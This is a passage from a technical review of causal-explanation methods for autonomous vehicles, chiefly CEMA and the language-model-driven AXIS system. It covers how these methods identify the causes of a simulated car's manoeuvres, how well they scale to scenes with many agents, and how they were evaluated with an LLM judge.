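| 6 | yes | no | no | no | 22 |
| 7 | yes | no | yes | no | 21 |
| 8 | no | yes | no | no | 15 |
| 9 | no | no | yes | no | 16 |
| 10 | no | no | no | no | 17 |

To find the mechanistic causes, the method compares how often the focal car changes lanes with and without each event. The focal car changes lanes in four of the six runs in which the other car slows and in none of the remaining four, a correlation of 0.67. It changes lanes in four of the seven runs with a cut-in and in none of the remaining three, a correlation of 0.53. It changes lanes in two of the five runs in which the oncoming car speeds up and in two of the five in which that car does not, a correlation of 0.

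Every lane change in the table follows a cut-in and occurs when a car is slowing. The slowing correlates more strongly with the lane change because it is rarer than the cut-in, as the green ball was in Alice's game. CEMA would use regression weights instead of these correlations and would rank the cut-in and the slowing in separate lists because they belong to different slices.

To find the purpose of the lane change, CEMA would simulate a second batch of runs from just before the car changed lanes. Runs 1 to 7 can serve as that batch here because the cut-in has already happened in them. The car takes an average of 20 seconds in the four runs with a lane change and 24 seconds in the three without, a difference of 4 seconds. If no other reward differs as much, CEMA reports the shorter journey as the purpose.

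Over all ten runs in the table, the average time without a lane change is also 20 seconds, so the advantage of changing lanes disappears. This is because nobody cuts in during runs 8 to 10, so the car stays in its lane and arrives quickly. The later rewind removes these runs from the comparison.

Comparing average times over all the runs understates how much time changing lanes saves, because the car tends to stay in its lane when staying adds little time. That comparison gives a saving of 4 seconds. In runs 1 to 5, where the other car cuts in and slows, changing lanes takes 20 seconds on average and staying takes 29, a saving of 9 seconds. Gyevnar and colleagues model this step on randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives a treatment, but here the planner chooses the action based on the traffic. Forcing the car to stay in its lane in runs 1 to 4 would measure the saving directly.

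The ranking of purposes also depends on units, because CEMA orders the rewards by the size of the difference. A difference of 4 seconds cannot be compared with a difference in sideways acceleration until both are on a common scale.

### Four scenes with expert explanations

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on the lane change and three other scenes, all of which came with explanations by the researchers who had built IGP2. In each scene, the focal car takes advantage of something it has inferred about another driver:

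- At a junction where it should give way, the focal car sees a vehicle stop. Stopping makes sense only if that driver wants to turn left and is waiting for oncoming traffic, so the focal car pulls out without waiting.
- At a roundabout, a vehicle moves to the right-hand lane, which suggests that it will leave at the next exit. The focal car enters at once.
- At a busy road, a driver in a slow queue stops and leaves a gap after another vehicle has passed. The focal car merges into the gap.

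They simulated 100 runs for each question, and CEMA's answers agreed with the expert explanations. In the lane-change scene, the leading purpose was a shorter time to the destination. The leading cause from the earlier slice was the initially faster car cutting in, and the leading cause from the later slice was the same car slowing down to turn right. At the junction, CEMA's answer was that stopping would have lengthened the journey, and that pulling out was safe because the other vehicle "was turning left and stopped". At the busy road, the causes it gave were the driver who left the gap and the stationary vehicle at the head of the queue. The second is less obvious but sensible, because nobody could have held a gap open in a moving queue.

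CEMA also gave consistent answers to "Why will you change lanes?" and "Why aren't you going straight?", which are about the same choice. To answer a question about an action the car did not take, CEMA compares the runs that contain that action with the runs that contain the actual one.

The experts knew how the planner worked, so their explanations are a reasonable standard for why it acted. But they were not independent, because Stefano Albrecht is an author of both the planner and CEMA. The agreement was also judged by comparing sentences, without a score. Four scenes, even with several questions about each, can show that the method works as intended but are too few to show how often it would fail in ordinary traffic. Gyevnar and colleagues also ran a test with added irrelevant vehicles, up to twenty in all, and a separate study in which people rated the explanations.

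### Fewer runs and worse predictions

Simulations take time, so Gyevnar and colleagues checked how many runs CEMA needs. They drew 50 batches of each size, from 5, 10 and so on up to 100 runs, and calculated the weights for each batch. The weights of the main causes grew with batch size, but the method identified the right causes even from small batches. Although the confidence intervals were narrow throughout, they describe the average over 50 batches, and a passenger would get an explanation based on only one. With five runs, that batch may contain only one lane change, or none.

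To test the effect of poor predictions, they increased α from 0.1 to 31.62 in 20 steps, with 50 runs at each step. At the highest value, three paths with original probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 would each have a probability of about a third, so the predictions would give the planner almost no information about where the other vehicles were going. The weights fluctuated but stayed around the same values.

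This test makes the predictions vaguer without changing the list of possible paths. A manoeuvre that IGP2 leaves out has a probability of zero at every value of α. The result therefore shows that CEMA tolerates wrong probabilities, but it doesn't show whether CEMA tolerates missing manoeuvres or drivers who react unrealistically.

This stability is reassuring for an engineer, but it doesn't fit well with the psychological theory, in which probabilities matter a great deal. If green balls were as common as blue ones, Alice's two draws would count equally. One likely reason for the difference is that a regression weight, unlike a correlation, need not depend on how often a description applies. It measures how much the description shifts the odds of a lane change while the other descriptions stay fixed. In the ball game, a logistic regression with no limit on its weights would weight green and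 blue equally, however rare green was. In practice, software often penalises large weights, which makes the probabilities matter again to some extent. CEMA may still rank causes differently from the theory it is based on, and so from the people whose judgments that theory describes.

### When vehicles move together

Quillien (2020) explains in *When do we think that X caused Y?* that correlation measures causal strength only if the candidate cause can influence the outcome, the outcome does not influence the candidate, and no third factor influences both. Separate urns meet these conditions, but traffic often does not.

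Suppose the car that cut in brakes, and a van in the next lane to the right brakes whenever its driver sees those brake lights. The focal car reacts only to the car that cut in, but across the simulated runs, the van's braking coincides with the lane change almost as often as that car's braking does. A regression that includes both vehicles can sometimes separate their effects, because in a few runs one brakes without the other. If they always brake together, no analysis of these runs can show which one affected the focal car.

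CEMA can also list an effect of an action as one of its causes. Its later slice covers everything from the start of the lane change to the end of the run, including other drivers' reactions to it. If the focal car moves left and the driver behind speeds up to fill the space, that acceleration will correlate strongly with the lane change and may appear among its causes. CEMA cannot simply drop the later slice, because the planner acts on predictions, and the predicted slowing of the other car is a real reason for the lane change.

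Quillien and Lucas have a general version of their model for such cases. In an example from their *Supplementary Information*, seeing that the pavement is wet makes rain more likely, but pouring a bucket of water over it does not. The general version therefore gives every simulated world a twin, in which the candidate cause takes a new random value and everything that depends on it changes with it. The strength of the cause is the average difference between the twins, in standard deviations. In the traffic example, making the van brake in the twin would leave the focal car in its lane, so the van's score would be zero.

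CEMA uses only the correlation, which requires far fewer simulations. The same 100 runs serve for every description of every vehicle, whereas twins require new simulations for each description, so 30 descriptions would need 3,000 additional runs. Psychologists have also done little to check the general version against people's judgments. All the evidence Quillien and Lucas examined comes from situations in which the possible causes are independent of one another, except for a data set on which states won Joe Biden the 2020 US election.

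Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025), in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, identify causes by intervention rather than correlation. They first estimate from a driver's choice what that driver cared about at the time, such as speed or keeping a safe distance. They then plan the driver's next action twice, once in the observed scene and once in a scene where another vehicle continues its previous action. If the two plans differ by more than a set threshold, they count the other vehicle's action as a cause. A van that brakes at the same time as the driver would not count if its braking made no difference to the driver's plan.

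The researchers tested the method on 115 scenes from recordings of German motorways, and it improved on their earlier method. Each scene had two cars close together in one lane and several other vehicles. The researchers had no independent record of who influenced whom, so they assumed that the two close cars affected each other and that the other vehicles affected neither.

A single intervention can miss a cause when another cause would have produced the same action. If a lorry further ahead is braking too, the focal car would change lanes even if the other car had not slowed, so neither vehicle counts as a cause under this test, as with the two AI reviewers. People still distinguish between causes in such cases. In another of Quillien and Lucas's games, the player needed three coloured balls and drew four, so no single draw was necessary, yet participants gave the rare draws more credit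 than the common ones (6.5 against 5.4). CEMA allows for such cases by considering many possible versions of a scene, including some where the lorry is absent or does not brake.

Neither correlations nor twins solve cases where one cause acts just before another that would have had the same effect. Quillien acknowledges that his model gives Billy some credit for breaking the bottle, although Suzy's rock arrived first, because in some imagined worlds Billy's rock would have made the difference. CEMA would have the same trouble if a car cut in and caused a lane change that a lorry was about to force. Quillien suggests combining his model with a theory such as Halpern and Pearl's, which takes into account the events that actually led to the outcome.

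In AXIS, a later system, Gyevnár and colleagues intervene directly in the simulator by forcing an agent to act differently or removing it from the scene.

### What people have to supply

CEMA depends on researchers for the descriptions, the wording of the question and the forward model.

CEMA can name only causes that someone has described in advance. The list used in the driving tests covers the movements of vehicles and omits traffic lights, pedestrians and the weather. If a simulator varied the timing of a traffic light, and the focal car and its neighbours all stopped at red, CEMA would attribute the focal car's stop to its neighbours stopping. Gyevnar and colleagues reply that any system that explains itself in terms people understand needs such a list, and that their way of selecting causes works with any list. Both points are fair, and one short list was enough for all four scenes,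 but the method gives no warning when the real cause is missing from the list.

A researcher also translated every question into a form that specifies the type of question, the vehicle, the tense and the actions. CEMA uses the form to find when the action began and ended. Gyevnar and colleagues did this so that they could concentrate on selecting causes, and they acknowledge that real questions are "fuzzy and imprecise". A passenger who asks "why did you do that?" may mean the lane change or the braking just before it, and how far CEMA rewinds depends on which one the passenger means. Gyevnar (2024) writes in *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations* that he could not sufficiently address language processing, and he suggests using large language models for it.

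The forward model matters most because every explanation depends on its predictions. Gyevnar and colleagues assume that the model gives some probability to alternatives close to the observed facts, and they expect any reasonably expressive model to do so. But the model must also correctly predict how people react to those alternatives. At the busy road, the explanation depends on a driver who stops to let the focal car in. A model in which drivers never yield would produce no runs where this happens, and CEMA would have to attribute the merge to something else.

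A simulation may explain a car's action better if it repeats the car's mistaken predictions than if it matches the real traffic. Suppose the car changed lanes because it wrongly predicted that the vehicle ahead would slow down and turn. A simulation with the same wrong prediction would reveal the reason, while a perfect simulation of the traffic could hide it. This problem did not arise in the tests because the planner that drove the car also produced the simulations. An outside investigator with a different simulator would need to know what the car had predicted.

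## Adding irrelevant agents: the test with twenty

Researchers rarely know what caused a lane change on a real road, so it is hard to check an explanation of one. In a simulator, they can start with a scene where they know the causes, make it harder, and see whether the method still finds them. Gyevnar and colleagues did this by surrounding the focal car with vehicles that should not matter, up to twenty in all.

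### What a simulator lets researchers control

A researcher can restart a simulation from exactly the same moment as often as they like. Gyevnar and colleagues fixed the random seed, the number from which a program generates all its random choices, so anyone who reruns their code gets the same traffic. The researcher can then remove one vehicle and rerun the scene. Nobody can do this on a road, because real agents never replay their behaviour in the same surroundings (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023, *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*). The researcher also sets every driver's destination, so they can check a statement such as "it was going to turn right".

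Hidden and irrational agents test whether an explanation reflects what the focal agent observed and inferred. If a pedestrian is hidden from the focal car's sensors behind a parked lorry, an explanation that the car slowed down for her must be wrong, even if it sounds sensible. Or suppose that in CEMA's junction scene the other driver stops for no reason, and the focal car pulls out because it wrongly infers that he is waiting to turn left. The right explanation cites the stop and the mistaken inference, but does not cite the left turn itself, since it never happens.

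The researcher can add bystanders, agents that make no difference to the focal agent. A good explanation should leave them out. This test is too easy on its own, because a method that never mentions any other agent would pass it.

A bystander test needs at least one agent that matters. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) studied programs that predict where a pedestrian or vehicle will go next. They added randomly chosen agents to recorded scenes and used Shapley values to measure how much each agent contributed to prediction accuracy. On three common collections of recordings, the random agents contributed almost nothing, as they should. But the real neighbours contributed almost nothing either, because the predictions depended on the pedestrian's or vehicle's own past movement. In recordings of basketball games, real neighbours contributed clearly more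 than random ones. Removing all the neighbours there raised the error of one program, Trajectron++, by 36%, compared with about 3% at most on the other collections.

### Twenty vehicles and the same lane change

Gyevnar and colleagues enlarged the lane-change scene by adding two lanes to the main road and raising the number of vehicles to 20. The junction and busy-road scenes each had 16. For the roundabout, they report 4 vehicles in one place and 5 in another, and explain that the map was too compact to add more without significantly changing the focal car's behaviour. The vehicles started at random positions within set regions. The focal car took the same actions as before in every scene, so the causes from the original scenes could serve as the right answers.

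The twenty-vehicle scene produced 180 yes-or-no descriptions, about nine per vehicle, and most of them had no influence on the focal car. Gyevnar and colleagues plotted the ten largest weights for each enlarged scene and report that CEMA found the same relevant mechanistic and teleological causes as in the original scenes. Ten weights are enough to check the explanation a passenger would hear, since it mentions only one or two causes. But the plots leave out most of the 180 weights, and the test doesn't measure how clearly the weights separate the real causes from the irrelevant ones.

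The result shows that CEMA can still find strong causes among many irrelevant vehicles, but not that it can explain a scene in which twenty agents all influence one another. The added vehicles had to leave the focal car's behaviour unchanged, so they were likely to be ones that didn't matter to it. The researchers stopped adding vehicles at the roundabout because there was no room for irrelevant ones, yet explanation should be hardest in crowded scenes like this.

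The forward model also limits interaction. Each run draws the other vehicles' paths from predictions made beforehand, so one driver does not choose a route in response to another driver's choice in the same run.

The same action can also have different causes. If an added lorry brakes further ahead, the focal car could behave as before, yet the original explanation could now be incomplete. Removing the car that cut in and checking whether the focal car still changed lanes would reveal this.

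### Fitting 180 weights to 100 runs

Gyevnar and colleagues report simulating 100 runs for all scenes and give no other number for the enlarged ones. The regression therefore had more weights to fit than runs to fit them to. In that situation, many different sets of weights can usually reproduce the data perfectly, even when lane changes are assigned to runs at random. The descriptions overlap, which makes the problem a little smaller. For example, a vehicle that is speeding up is not slowing down.

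A rough calculation shows why CEMA could succeed anyway. If none of the 180 descriptions had anything to do with the lane change and all of them varied independently, each would still correlate with it by chance over 100 runs, typically by about 0.1, and the strongest correlation would be about 0.29. In the invented example of ten runs, the other car's slowing had a correlation of 0.67. A cause that strong would rank well above the irrelevant descriptions, but a real cause with a correlation of 0.2 would rank behind about eight of them.

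Adding more irrelevant agents makes chance correlations only slightly stronger. With 1,800 irrelevant descriptions instead of 180, the strongest chance correlation would rise from about 0.29 to 0.36, and increasing the number of runs from 100 to about 150 would bring it back to about 0.29.

Causes that work only in combination are much harder to find. The planner predicts up to three paths per vehicle, so 19 other vehicles can have more than a billion combinations of paths. If the focal car changes lanes only when three particular vehicles each take a specific one of three equally likely paths, it will change lanes in about four runs out of 100. The regression also has a weight only for each description separately, not for the combination.

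Gyevnar and colleagues used cross-validation, fitting the regression several times and leaving out a different part of the data each time. For the original lane-change scene, they divided the runs into five parts and repeated the procedure seven times. Cross-validation shows whether a few unusual runs determine the weights, but it is a weak check against chance correlations. These tend to appear in every fit because, with five parts, any two fits in one round share three-quarters of their runs. A new batch of 100 runs would be a stricter test. The finding that small batches are enough comes from the original scenes, which had far fewer descriptions.

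### Deleting road users that people judged irrelevant

Recordings of real traffic do not include labels showing who influenced whom. For *CausalAgents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people to label recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. Five people watched each 20-second recording and marked every road user that affected the self-driving car, including doubtful cases. A road user counted as causal if at least one of the five had marked it, and 24% of the causal road users were marked by only one person.

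On average, 13% of the road users in a scene were causal. At that rate, a scene with twenty would have two or three causal road users, so it is realistic that most road users in CEMA's enlarged scenes are bystanders.

Roelofs and colleagues then deleted road users from the recordings and tested three programs that predict the self-driving car's path, some of them in several versions. Each program proposed six paths, and its error was the average distance between the real path and the closest proposal. Deleting all the non-causal road users should have changed nothing, but it changed the error in a scene by an average of 0.07 to 0.23 metres, or 25% to 38% of the original error.

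Deleting the bystanders improved the predictions of the program MultiPath++ in 43% of scenes, so its average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. The error in a single scene changed by an average of 0.141 metres, counting increases and decreases alike.

| Deleted road users | Average change in error, ignoring direction (metres) |
|---|---|
| All causal | 0.145 |
| All non-causal | 0.131 |
| As many non-causal as there were causal | 0.051 |
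| All stationary | 0.089 |

The programs were nearly three times as sensitive to deleting causal road users as to deleting the same number of non-causal ones. But there were so many non-causal road users that their small effects added up to nearly the same total.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons. The programs may have learned accidental patterns, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. They may use other vehicles to work out where the road goes, although they also receive a map. They may also have seen few nearly empty scenes in training, in which case part of the effect comes from the deletion making the scene unusual.

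These results complicate the rule that a good explanation leaves out bystanders. The labels record which road users should matter to a driver. If a car's software changes its prediction because of cars parked far away, an explanation that leaves them out will sound sensible to a passenger but mislead an engineer. Researchers therefore have to check that the added agents make no difference to the focal agent before they mark an explanation wrong for mentioning them. Gyevnar and colleagues did part of this by making sure the focal car's actions stayed the same.

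### Influence that passes through a third agent

The labellers did not have to trace chains of influence. For example, if the first of five cars in a queue braked and the self-driving car behind them eventually had to brake too, the labellers needed to mark only the car directly ahead. Rahimi and colleagues criticise this omission. In their example, the focal pedestrian has to slow down for a second pedestrian, who changed course only because of an elderly pedestrian.

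They used a simulator called ORCA, in which agents follow rules for avoiding collisions, to create scenes with 8 to 18 agents. They then removed one agent at a time and measured how far the focal agent's path moved. An agent whose removal moved the path substantially counted as a direct cause if the focal agent could see it at some point, and as an indirect cause otherwise. These labels come from interventions rather than from human judgment.

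Rahimi and colleagues used six programs to predict the focal agent's path with and without each neighbour, and compared the predicted change with the simulated one. In the simulator's units of distance, the average error was 0.02 to 0.05 for non-causal agents, 0.33 to 0.72 for direct causes and 0.35 to 0.72 for indirect causes. All six programs did slightly worse on indirect causes than on direct ones. A closer look at one program, AutoBots, showed that it usually underestimated the effects.

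Rahimi and colleagues conclude that prediction programs are already partly robust to bystanders and that their main weakness is underestimating indirect causes. The second conclusion is better supported than the first. A program that ignored every neighbour would have no error on the non-causal agents, so a small error there does not show that a program can distinguish bystanders from causes. The first conclusion also contradicts the CausalAgents results less directly than it seems to, because this study removed agents one at a time, while the largest bystander effects in CausalAgents came from deleting all the bystanders together.

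Removing agents together can also change the right answer. In the simulated scenes, the focal agent often behaved differently when more than two non-causal neighbours were removed at once. Each agent may be unnecessary only because the others are there, as with the two AI reviewers who both approved faulty code. So testing the vehicles in CEMA's enlarged scenes one by one would not prove that they were irrelevant as a group.

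### Tests with more agents since 2025

Newer work does not always use larger scenes. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining collective behaviour, was tested in four settings with two or three agents each. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) analysed Waymo scenes with up to 24 agents, a limit they set to save computing time. They also repeated the deletion test with the CausalAgents labels on two newer prediction programs, MTR and EDA. Deleting the causal road users changed the error by 62% and 73%, while deleting the non-causal ones changed it by 13% and 17%. These programs separated the two groups much better than the 2022 programs did, although differences in training and set-up prevent an exact comparison.

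Jost and colleagues also calculated whether each road user improved or worsened the predictions. For QEANet, a program they tested on another set of recordings, using only the helpful road users reduced the error from 1.053 to 0.961 metres. Part of that gain comes from hindsight, because they needed the real path to identify the helpful road users, and even random influences will sometimes improve a prediction.

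Their comparison of five copies of QEANet is more worrying for anyone who wants to explain such a program. The copies had the same design and training data but different random seeds, and they agreed on which road users were helpful hardly more often than chance. A single copy gave consistent results when they ran it repeatedly. An explanation that names the road users behind a prediction could therefore be true of one copy but not another.

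Two other projects use the idea of causal agents to build harder tests. *ControlledShifts* (2026) sets aside the 15% of scenes with the most background agents, removes those agents, and uses the edited scenes for testing. The programs train on the remaining scenes as recorded. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) evaluates learned traffic simulators on the agents that directly affect the self-driving car. This second test matters for CEMA, because a forward model would produce bad explanations if it moved parked and distant cars realistically but mispredicted the car that cuts in.

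Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, come closest to a test with twenty agents that influence one another. They simulated an economy and a market with ten language-model agents each, and a social network with twenty. They scored every action for its contribution to an extreme event, such as a sharp polarisation of opinion, then replaced the ten highest-scoring actions with safe ones and ran the simulation again. In the network, polarisation fell by 9% to 40%, depending on the language model, compared with 3% to 15% when they replaced ten random actions. The scores therefore identified actions that mattered even though the agents reacted to one another. But the scores explain a group outcome rather than one agent's action, and the simulations included no agents known to be irrelevant, so they could not test whether a method wrongly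 gives such agents high scores.

The largest study by number of agents is *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), which covers 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky over two weeks. It divides measures of a topic's activity into shares for each user, based on the user's followers, posts and replies received. The calculation is fast because it never re-runs the network or models how one user's post changed what another user did, so the study doesn't test influence between users. The paper states that the shares are not claims of counterfactual causation.

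### Varying the number of agents and the density of influence separately

A harder test would separate the number of agents, n, from the number of other agents that directly influence each one, d. The tests above do not do this. For example, the denser set of scenes that Rahimi and colleagues built changed the crowding and added non-causal agents at the same time.

Language-model agents that exchange messages would suit such a test, because the researcher can set d by choosing whose messages each agent receives. Setting d is harder in traffic, because drivers must react to the car in front to avoid hitting it. The table gives the number of direct influences in each version of the test.

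| Agents | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 160 |

When d = 0, the correct explanation is always that no other agent mattered, so this column would show which methods report causes that don't exist. CEMA's experiment resembled moving down one column near the left, because the number of vehicles grew while the influences on the focal car stayed the same.

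The number of possible causes depends more on d than on n. After two rounds of messages, at most two agents can have influenced the focal agent when d = 1, at most six when d = 2, and up to all 19 others in a team of twenty when d = 4. Doubling the team to forty raises the last number only to 20 and leaves the other two unchanged.

To find the true causes, the researcher would replace each agent's messages with neutral ones and rerun the scene from the same random seed. The researcher would then do the same for every pair of agents, to catch cases where either agent alone would have been enough to cause the outcome. For twenty agents, this means 19 single changes and 171 pairs. At 100 runs each, that is 19,000 runs, which take little computation with simple programs but a lot with large language models. The score should count the real causes an explanation names and the irrelevant agents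 it wrongly includes, with direct and indirect causes listed separately. The researcher should also repeat the test on a new batch of runs.

If a method becomes less accurate as n grows and d stays the same, chance correlations are the likely problem, and more runs should help. If it becomes less accurate as d grows and n stays the same, the causes probably move together or work only in combination. More runs of the same kind may then not reduce the error, and the method would have to change agents' actions directly.

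## Letting a language model question the simulator

CEMA requires researchers to list the possible causes in advance and translate each question into a fixed form. AXIS, the later system by Gyevnár and colleagues, gives much of this work to a large language model. The model reads a question in plain English, chooses an experiment for the simulator to run, reads the result and drafts an explanation. It repeats this for up to ten rounds, stopping earlier if it answers "DONE", and then writes a final explanation based on all the rounds.

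### Four queries and a list of manoeuvres

The language model can send the simulator four kinds of query:

- remove(1) takes vehicle 1 out of the scene from the start;
- whatif(1, [turn], 40) makes vehicle 1 turn at time step 40;
- add([2, 68], [−3, 14]) puts a new vehicle at one position and gives it another position as its goal;
- what(1, 40) looks up what vehicle 1 was doing at step 40.

The remove, whatif and add queries are interventions. A what query changes nothing, so it cannot establish a cause by itself.

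The simulator records positions, speeds, steering and acceleration, but language models handle long lists of numbers badly. AXIS therefore also translates motion into named manoeuvres. Each manoeuvre has a start condition, a driving rule and an end condition, and AXIS checks the recorded motion against these conditions until it finds a match. In an example from Gyevnár and colleagues, a car approaches a junction, and its 43 sampled positions and speeds become "follow lane" for steps 0 to 72, "give way" for steps 73 to 120 and "stop" for steps 121 to 128. The translation also works in reverse, so when the language model specifies a turn, the simulator supplies the steering and acceleration.

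AXIS has a version of CEMA's limitation, because researchers still have to write the list of manoeuvres and the language model can only query the simulator about manoeuvres on that list.

### The lane change as four queries

Gyevnár and colleagues illustrate AXIS with the lane change from the earlier sections. Vehicle 0 is the focal car, vehicle 1 cuts in, and vehicle 2 waits at the junction.

| Query | Result from the simulator | Language model's conclusion |
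|---|---|---|
| what(1, 40) | Vehicle 1 was changing lanes to the right | Vehicle 1 was merging into the focal car's lane |
| remove(1) | The focal car stays in its lane | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1 |
| whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40) | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient |
| what(2, 60) | Vehicle 2 was giving way | Vehicle 2 had no influence |

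The final explanation is that the focal car moved left because vehicle 1's lane change had blocked its path and slowed it down. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 got vehicle 1's role backwards, writing that vehicle 1 had moved ahead, "creating space" that the focal car then used.

The remove and whatif queries provide good evidence. Forcing the focal car to stay in its lane measures what the lane change gained, which CEMA estimates only indirectly. The conclusion about vehicle 2 is less well supported, because a vehicle that gives way can still influence others. The language model should have removed vehicle 2 to test this. Removing vehicle 1 also doesn't show whether the cut-in or the slowing mattered more, because it eliminates both.

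AXIS runs one simulation per query, while CEMA compares 100 runs. Gyevnár and colleagues base AXIS on the counterfactual effect size model, but AXIS never calculates how strongly a cause correlates with the action, and the language model selects which causes to mention. Each query changes only one vehicle, so AXIS can miss the causes of an over-determined action.

### Ten scenes, five models and a judge

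Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on 22 questions about ten driving scenes with two to five vehicles each. In five of the scenes, CEMA's four and a simple lane change before an exit, everyone drives rationally.

Two scenes contain an irrational driver. In one, the driver slows down as if waiting to turn left, then speeds up, goes straight and collides with the focal car. In the other, the driver keeps changing lanes back and forth.

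The last three scenes contain a vehicle that the focal car cannot see at first. In one, a building blocks the focal car's view to the left, but the car sees a driver on the main road stop. The focal car infers that the driver is giving way to an oncoming vehicle behind the building, so it stops too.

Five language models generated the explanations. Gyevnár and colleagues also tried small models, with up to seven billion parameters, but these only copied text from their instructions. For the baseline, each of the five models explained the same scenes from the record alone, without a simulator.

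Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged the explanations. It rated how complete, satisfying and detailed each one was, and how much it helped in deciding when to trust the car. Gyevnár and colleagues combined these ratings into a preference score from 1 to 5. Claude also rated correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing each explanation with one written by the researchers. It then used the explanation and the record of the scene to predict the car's goal and next manoeuvre, choosing from four options for each.

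The table gives the scores without and with the simulator.

| Model | Preference | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next manoeuvre predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 2.81 → 2.36 | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.19 → 3.15 | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
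| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |
| No explanation | – | – | 56% | 53% |

Correctness rose for all five models, and goal prediction rose for four. Preference and prediction of the next manoeuvre each rose for two models and fell for three.

The changes in prediction are small for a test with 22 questions. The abstract reports that AXIS improves goal prediction by 23%, but this is a relative increase, which for GPT-4.1 means a rise from 59% to 73%, or three more correct answers. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, only Llama's improvement in predicting manoeuvres is more than twice its standard error. None of the five improvements in correctness is more than twice its standard error, although it is somewhat reassuring that they all go in the same direction.

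Averaged over the five models, the judge predicted the goal correctly 65% of the time with AXIS's explanations, 52% with the baseline explanations and 56% with none. For the next manoeuvre, the figures were 57%, 53% and 53%. So AXIS's explanations may have helped with goals, but they did little for manoeuvres. Llama's large improvement started from 27%, about half the judge's accuracy with no explanation, so much of the improvement came from its explanations no longer misleading the judge.

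Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on manoeuvres because their longer explanations named more causes and confused the judge. They also attribute DeepSeek-V3's low correctness to its failure to use the remove and whatif queries. But DeepSeek-V3 already had the lowest score without a simulator, and it improved the second most of the five models when given one.

### Irrational drivers and hidden vehicles

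Gyevnár and colleagues also report correctness for each scene, averaged over all of AXIS's rounds. Combining these figures for the five models, weighting each question equally, shows where the improvement came from.

| Scenes | Questions | Correctness without simulator | Correctness with AXIS, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rational | 13 | 3.05 | 3.42 |
| Irrational driver | 3 | 3.73 | 3.68 |
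| Hidden vehicle | 6 | 3.33 | 3.35 |

Correctness improved only in the scenes where everyone drove rationally and the focal car could see the relevant vehicles. Three questions are too few to support a firm conclusion about irrational drivers, but the pattern fits what Gyevnár and colleagues found when they read the explanations.

The language models mostly ignored irrational behaviour and concentrated on the focal car. They seemed to treat every driver as following the rules, and none of their queries made a driver act irrationally. In the collision scene, removing the other driver would show that he was involved, but not what he did wrong. A more useful query would make him turn left, as his slowing had suggested he would. If that prevents the collision, the explanation should cite his decision to go straight on.

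Earlier research found the same assumption outside driving. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict people's choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the highest expected value. People's actual choices correlated with that strategy at only 0.48. Some newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also overestimated how strategically people play a number-guessing game, in an experiment described in the Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

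People reading an explanation may not notice the mistake. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to infer what someone wanted from what they had chosen, its answers correlated at 0.97 with people's inferences. People also tend to assume that others act rationally, so an explanation that leaves out a driver's blunder may seem natural to them.

One possible remedy is to put imperfect drivers into the simulator. In *More than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) model an agent whose memory fades, and their method recovers how limited its memory is from fewer than 100 steps of simulated navigation. With a model like this, AXIS could test whether a driver who had forgotten about the focal car would behave as the real driver did. Zhu and colleagues did not test their method on traffic.

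Scenes with hidden vehicles led to different errors. The instructions told the language models that some vehicles might be hidden, but some explanations still left out the hidden vehicle, while others treated every vehicle except the focal car as hidden. The add query could have helped, because a language model could use it to place a vehicle behind the building and check whether the visible driver then stopped. But most models mainly used remove and whatif, which can only change known vehicles.

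All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and current models may handle these scenes better. The scenes would test this well because they include cases where the obvious explanation is wrong.

### Choosing the best round

The way Gyevnár and colleagues selected explanations favours AXIS in the main results. AXIS drafts an explanation in every round, and they reported the round that the judge rated highest for preference and correctness combined, while the baseline had only one attempt. A user would not have this advantage, because nobody rates the drafts before the user receives the answer.

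The average correctness of the five models was 3.22 without a simulator, 3.65 for AXIS's best rounds and 3.44 for all its rounds. About half of the improvement therefore disappears when every round counts, and almost none remains for Llama and DeepSeek-R1. This comparison is somewhat unfair to AXIS because it includes drafts that the language model wrote after only one or two simulations.

A fairer test would score the final explanation that AXIS gives the user. Some of the improvement could come from the extra attempts rather than the simulations, so the test should also include a baseline in which the language model revises its answer several times without a simulator.

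More rounds do not always help. In round seven, Llama's query tended to be unrelated to its earlier ones, for example about removing a vehicle it had not yet tested, and it then based its explanation on that result alone. The scores fell, then mostly recovered in the next round. The other models usually stopped before the tenth round.

The correctness scores have two smaller problems. Gyevnár and colleagues used the scores on three of the ten scenes to decide what information to give the language models, then included the same scenes in the final results. In the scene with the simple lane change, the focal car moves right, but the researchers' explanation gives the direction as left, so the judge may have marked correct answers to two of the 22 questions as wrong.

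### Using a language model as judge

Gyevnár and colleagues used a language model instead of people in their evaluation because studies with people are expensive and hard to control. They acknowledge that there is only preliminary evidence that a language model can stand in for people.

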